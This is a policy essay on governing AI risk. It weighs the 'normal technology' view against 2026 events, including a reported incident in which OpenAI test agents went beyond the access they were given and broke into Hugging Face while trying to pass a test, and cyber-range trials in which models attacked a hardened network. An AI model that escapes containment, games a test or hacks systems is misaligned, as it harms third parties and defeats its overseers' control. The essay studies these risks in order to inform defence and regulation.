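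One argument about deliberate misuse is that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or from a criminal who has already collected the target's personal details. Training the model to refuse would therefore either block legitimate work or fail to stop misuse. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better defences, and they work regardless of who wrote the message.

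Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, though research could settle the question. They doubt the risk mainly because organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would fail at that stage, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They consider it a serious engineering problem when a model conceals its behaviour, and they think better AI would also help to detect this.

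They advocate resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They reject "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model with any given ability keeps falling. Nonproliferation would also leave many users dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. They would adopt early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers however AI turns out. They also favour open models, though they concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their essay sets aside military AI, one of the main obstacles to an agreement between the United States and China.

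### What the events of 2026 do to that case

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic effects but not their account of risk. He argued that AI can become dangerous in ways even its developers don't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, their case rests on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

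They consider a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal political process. As a warning, they cite the US government's past attempt to restrict encryption because criminals might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. They think limits on access could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because open-weight models are not far behind the restricted models.

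That reply came before the break-in, and the break-in contradicts part of the original argument. OpenAI had not given its agents access to Hugging Face or even to the internet, so granting access gradually as a system earns trust offered no protection. The agents behaved much like the robot that steals paperclips, but the immediate shutdown did not follow, because OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected agents trained to pursue a narrow score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but these agents were effective enough to break into a technology company.

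Other details support them. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is closer to a familiar engineering problem than to a plan to seize power. Control at the source had failed, but Hugging Face's own security stopped the agents before their developer noticed, which shows that resilience worked in this case. A school or small clinic would probably have been less able to stop them.

A duty to contain models during tests also fits the standard for ordinary regulation in *AI as Normal Technology*. The harm has now happened, the burden would fall on the companies that run the tests, and a legislature could pass the rule in the normal way. Someone can therefore accept most of the paper and still support regulating what happens inside a laboratory. The remaining disagreement is about limits on building more capable models at all, and July's evidence is much weaker on that question.

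### Whether wide use adds danger of its own

Shared adoption would put AI into more hospitals, banks and power companies, giving attackers more targets. An agent that can read records and make payments is more useful than a chatbot, but it can also do more damage if someone takes it over. Fast adoption makes these risks worse. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that safety regulation would be harder if AI spread before regulators could respond, though they had seen no example of that in important tasks.

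A common certificate could also concentrate use on a few models. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use one certified model, which has a 2% chance each year of a flaw that forces every user to switch it off. If the hospitals are instead split equally among four models, each with the same 2% chance of such a flaw, independent of the others, the expected number of hospitals affected is still 20 a year. The chance that at least one model fails rises from 2% to about 8%, but the chance that all 1,000 hospitals lose their model in the same year falls from one in 50 to about one in six million. An agreement should therefore certify several models for each important task, preferably ones that were not trained on one another's answers.

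Adoption also helps fund frontier development, because developers can spend hospitals' subscription fees on training their next models. The effect is probably small for a program that only reads scans and larger for a general model sold to many industries. Wide use also has a safety benefit, because doctors who check thousands of answers will find faults that a laboratory missed. But someone has to collect their reports, and the benefit comes too late for a fault that causes great harm the first time it occurs.

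### Attackers, defenders and graded access

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of a danger that can arise before adoption. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

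The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A bank with a good security team would be harder to break into, and OpenAI's customers would not get the unprotected version. But criminals who obtained a comparable model without safeguards could attack a thousand networks for about $168,000, if each attack cost as much as the test.

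Defenders could run the same number of tests on their own networks for the same money, and they know their systems better than an outsider does. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws, and that defenders gained from them even though anyone could download them. Hugging Face concluded from the break-in that platforms need to use AI in their defence "to keep pace", according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Nvidia, IBM, Cloudflare and other companies have since formed an alliance to build open security tools.

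But defenders must also repair the flaws they find. A software company can repair its product within days, but a hospital may have to test the repair on old equipment and install it without interrupting care. An attacker needs to find only one hospital that hasn't installed it. Better models will therefore probably help large software companies more than attackers, but attackers more than hospitals, at least at first. Kapoor and Narayanan also list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. An adoption programme could help protect them by paying for repairs and security staff as well as AI.

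Graded access is meant to give defenders a head start. On November 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A security firm with access to Mythos can thus look for flaws using abilities that an anonymous customer can't easily turn to attacks.

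Someone has to decide who qualifies for access, and that decision matters for an agreement between rivals. A Chinese bank has a good reason to test its own network, but Anthropic restricts access in China, and an American official might fear that the bank would pass the tool to the Chinese army. The two governments could let an approved company run the tests and send each bank only its own results. That would protect the tool, though the bank would have to let a foreign model examine its weaknesses. Graded access also does not cover a laboratory's internal copies, which may have no safeguards.

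Rules on use can't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its restrictions. If the developers of these models stay six to nine months behind the leading models, one that matches GPT-6.2 Astra could be free to download by the summer of 2027. It may take longer, since Chinese models have done particularly badly on network attacks. Hospitals and software companies would have until then to prepare, and current American policy does little to give them more time. The US government used export controls to take Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, but it exempted open-weight models from its framework for reviewing new models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

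A general ban on open weights would be a poor response. Defenders use those models too, the Indonesian hospitals rely on one, and a ban would not have prevented July's break-in, which involved only closed models. It would be more reasonable to ask developers to test each new model for cyber ability and, for the few that exceed a dangerous level, to delay publishing the parameters until defenders have had time to use the models. China would have to apply that rule to open models, its most successful AI export. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts thought Xi hinted at such restrictions when he said at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization that AI must remain under human control.

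### Proposals to slow development

Other proposals deal with development directly. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI could soon do much of the work of building its successors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Both companies had paused some training after their July incidents and then largely restarted it.

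By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes as a proposed slowdown. Concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Trump–Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The letter did not specify how pacing would work, including who would measure progress and what would happen to a company that went too fast. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Bessent had rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

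The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed a more modest start for the September talks. The two governments would:

- open a line for urgent AI safety concerns
- define a "genuine security threat", as distinct from ordinary competition
- set up a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions to pace development
- declare that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public
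- have their presidents issue a joint statement on the danger of losing control

The second item used wording from a Chinese state television post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. The Center also suggested that American officials begin by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face incident. None of the five items would by itself slow anyone's AI development. In September the governments agreed on an incident channel and a further round of talks, which covers the first item and part of the third. They did not announce a definition of a threat or a plan to discuss pacing.

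Publishing control research is the item that would help a shared-adoption agreement most. Better containment would protect a Chinese laboratory's neighbours as well as its owners, and the Center argues that publishing some methods could help the United States even if China did not reciprocate. But some details would have to stay private, because fully describing how a monitoring system works could help someone train a model to evade it.

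A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, is far stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training by the total number of computing operations:

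| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the upper limit would prohibit any new training run larger than about a quarter of that size. The draft would also prohibit any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. If each chip did 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks but take about four years to reach the upper limit. A small hidden group of chips could therefore break the monitoring rule but not quickly train a forbidden model. Restrictions on research would stop developers from evading the limits with better algorithms.

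People could keep using existing AI, but the chip rule would affect them. The planned GLM-5.5 needs 38 H100s just to hold one copy, so a hospital that wanted to run such a model on its own servers would have to have those servers monitored. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful new abilities and the American lead, and that governments don't yet have the political will. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

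The proposals would have affected July's incident very differently:

| Approach | What it would restrict | Likely effect on a break-in like July's |
|---|---|---|
| Shared adoption, released products only | How companies sell and use AI | Little, apart from better defences at the target |
| Shared adoption that includes internal use | How laboratories contain models and report escapes | Less likely, and the developer would have to report it |
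| Center for American Progress agenda | Nothing at first | A faster warning if the developer noticed |
| Coordinated pacing | The speed of frontier work, by a method still to be agreed | More time to improve containment |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | New training, related research and unmonitored chips | The prototype would probably not have existed, but existing models could still escape |

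The last row assumes that the prototype used more than 10²⁴ operations, which is almost certain for a frontier model in 2026.

### Whether shared adoption leads towards a slowdown or away from it

Shared adoption could prepare for a slowdown by creating some of the records needed to enforce limits. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Data centres that already reported how much computing they did for hospitals would give inspectors a baseline, although these reports can't prove what the remaining chips are doing. Officials would also have practised agreeing on tests and responding to failures. But they could become very good at checking AI that reads medical scans without learning how to inspect a frontier laboratory.

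Adoption is more promising as a complement, because it reduces what countries would lose in a slowdown. In the example of countries A and B, A could match B's gain by spreading its existing model more widely. If Ding is right that most of the benefit comes from use, a country that accepted a pause could keep growing richer from AI for years. Scher and colleagues rely on a similar incentive when they suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to countries that join. Indonesia has little reason to sign a treaty about superintelligence, but it might do so in return for servers, training and the right to keep using current models.

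Cooperation on adoption would become a distraction if governments treated it as a substitute for rules on development. Texts on adoption are easy to sign, as the APEC statements show, and they suit companies that oppose limits on development. Negotiators could spend two years on mutual recognition of medical tests, while AI models took only about eight months to progress from the British institute's weakest network to its hardest. If AI-driven research shortens that interval, an agreement that reaches laboratories only at its final stage may come too late.

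Rules on containment could come first instead, since they require neither government to pause or give up its lead. They would also answer the demand in the Chinese television post that Washington first prove that any rules bind American companies equally. The same duties would then apply to Z.ai and Moonshot. Neither side could be sure that the other's laboratories reported every escape, but in July the first public sign came from the victim, three days before OpenAI noticed anything. Companies that suffer such attacks could therefore report them directly to a contact in each country, who would ask the laboratories to check their agents. At the next round of talks, each government could begin by explaining how its laboratories isolate a model when they test it without safeguards.
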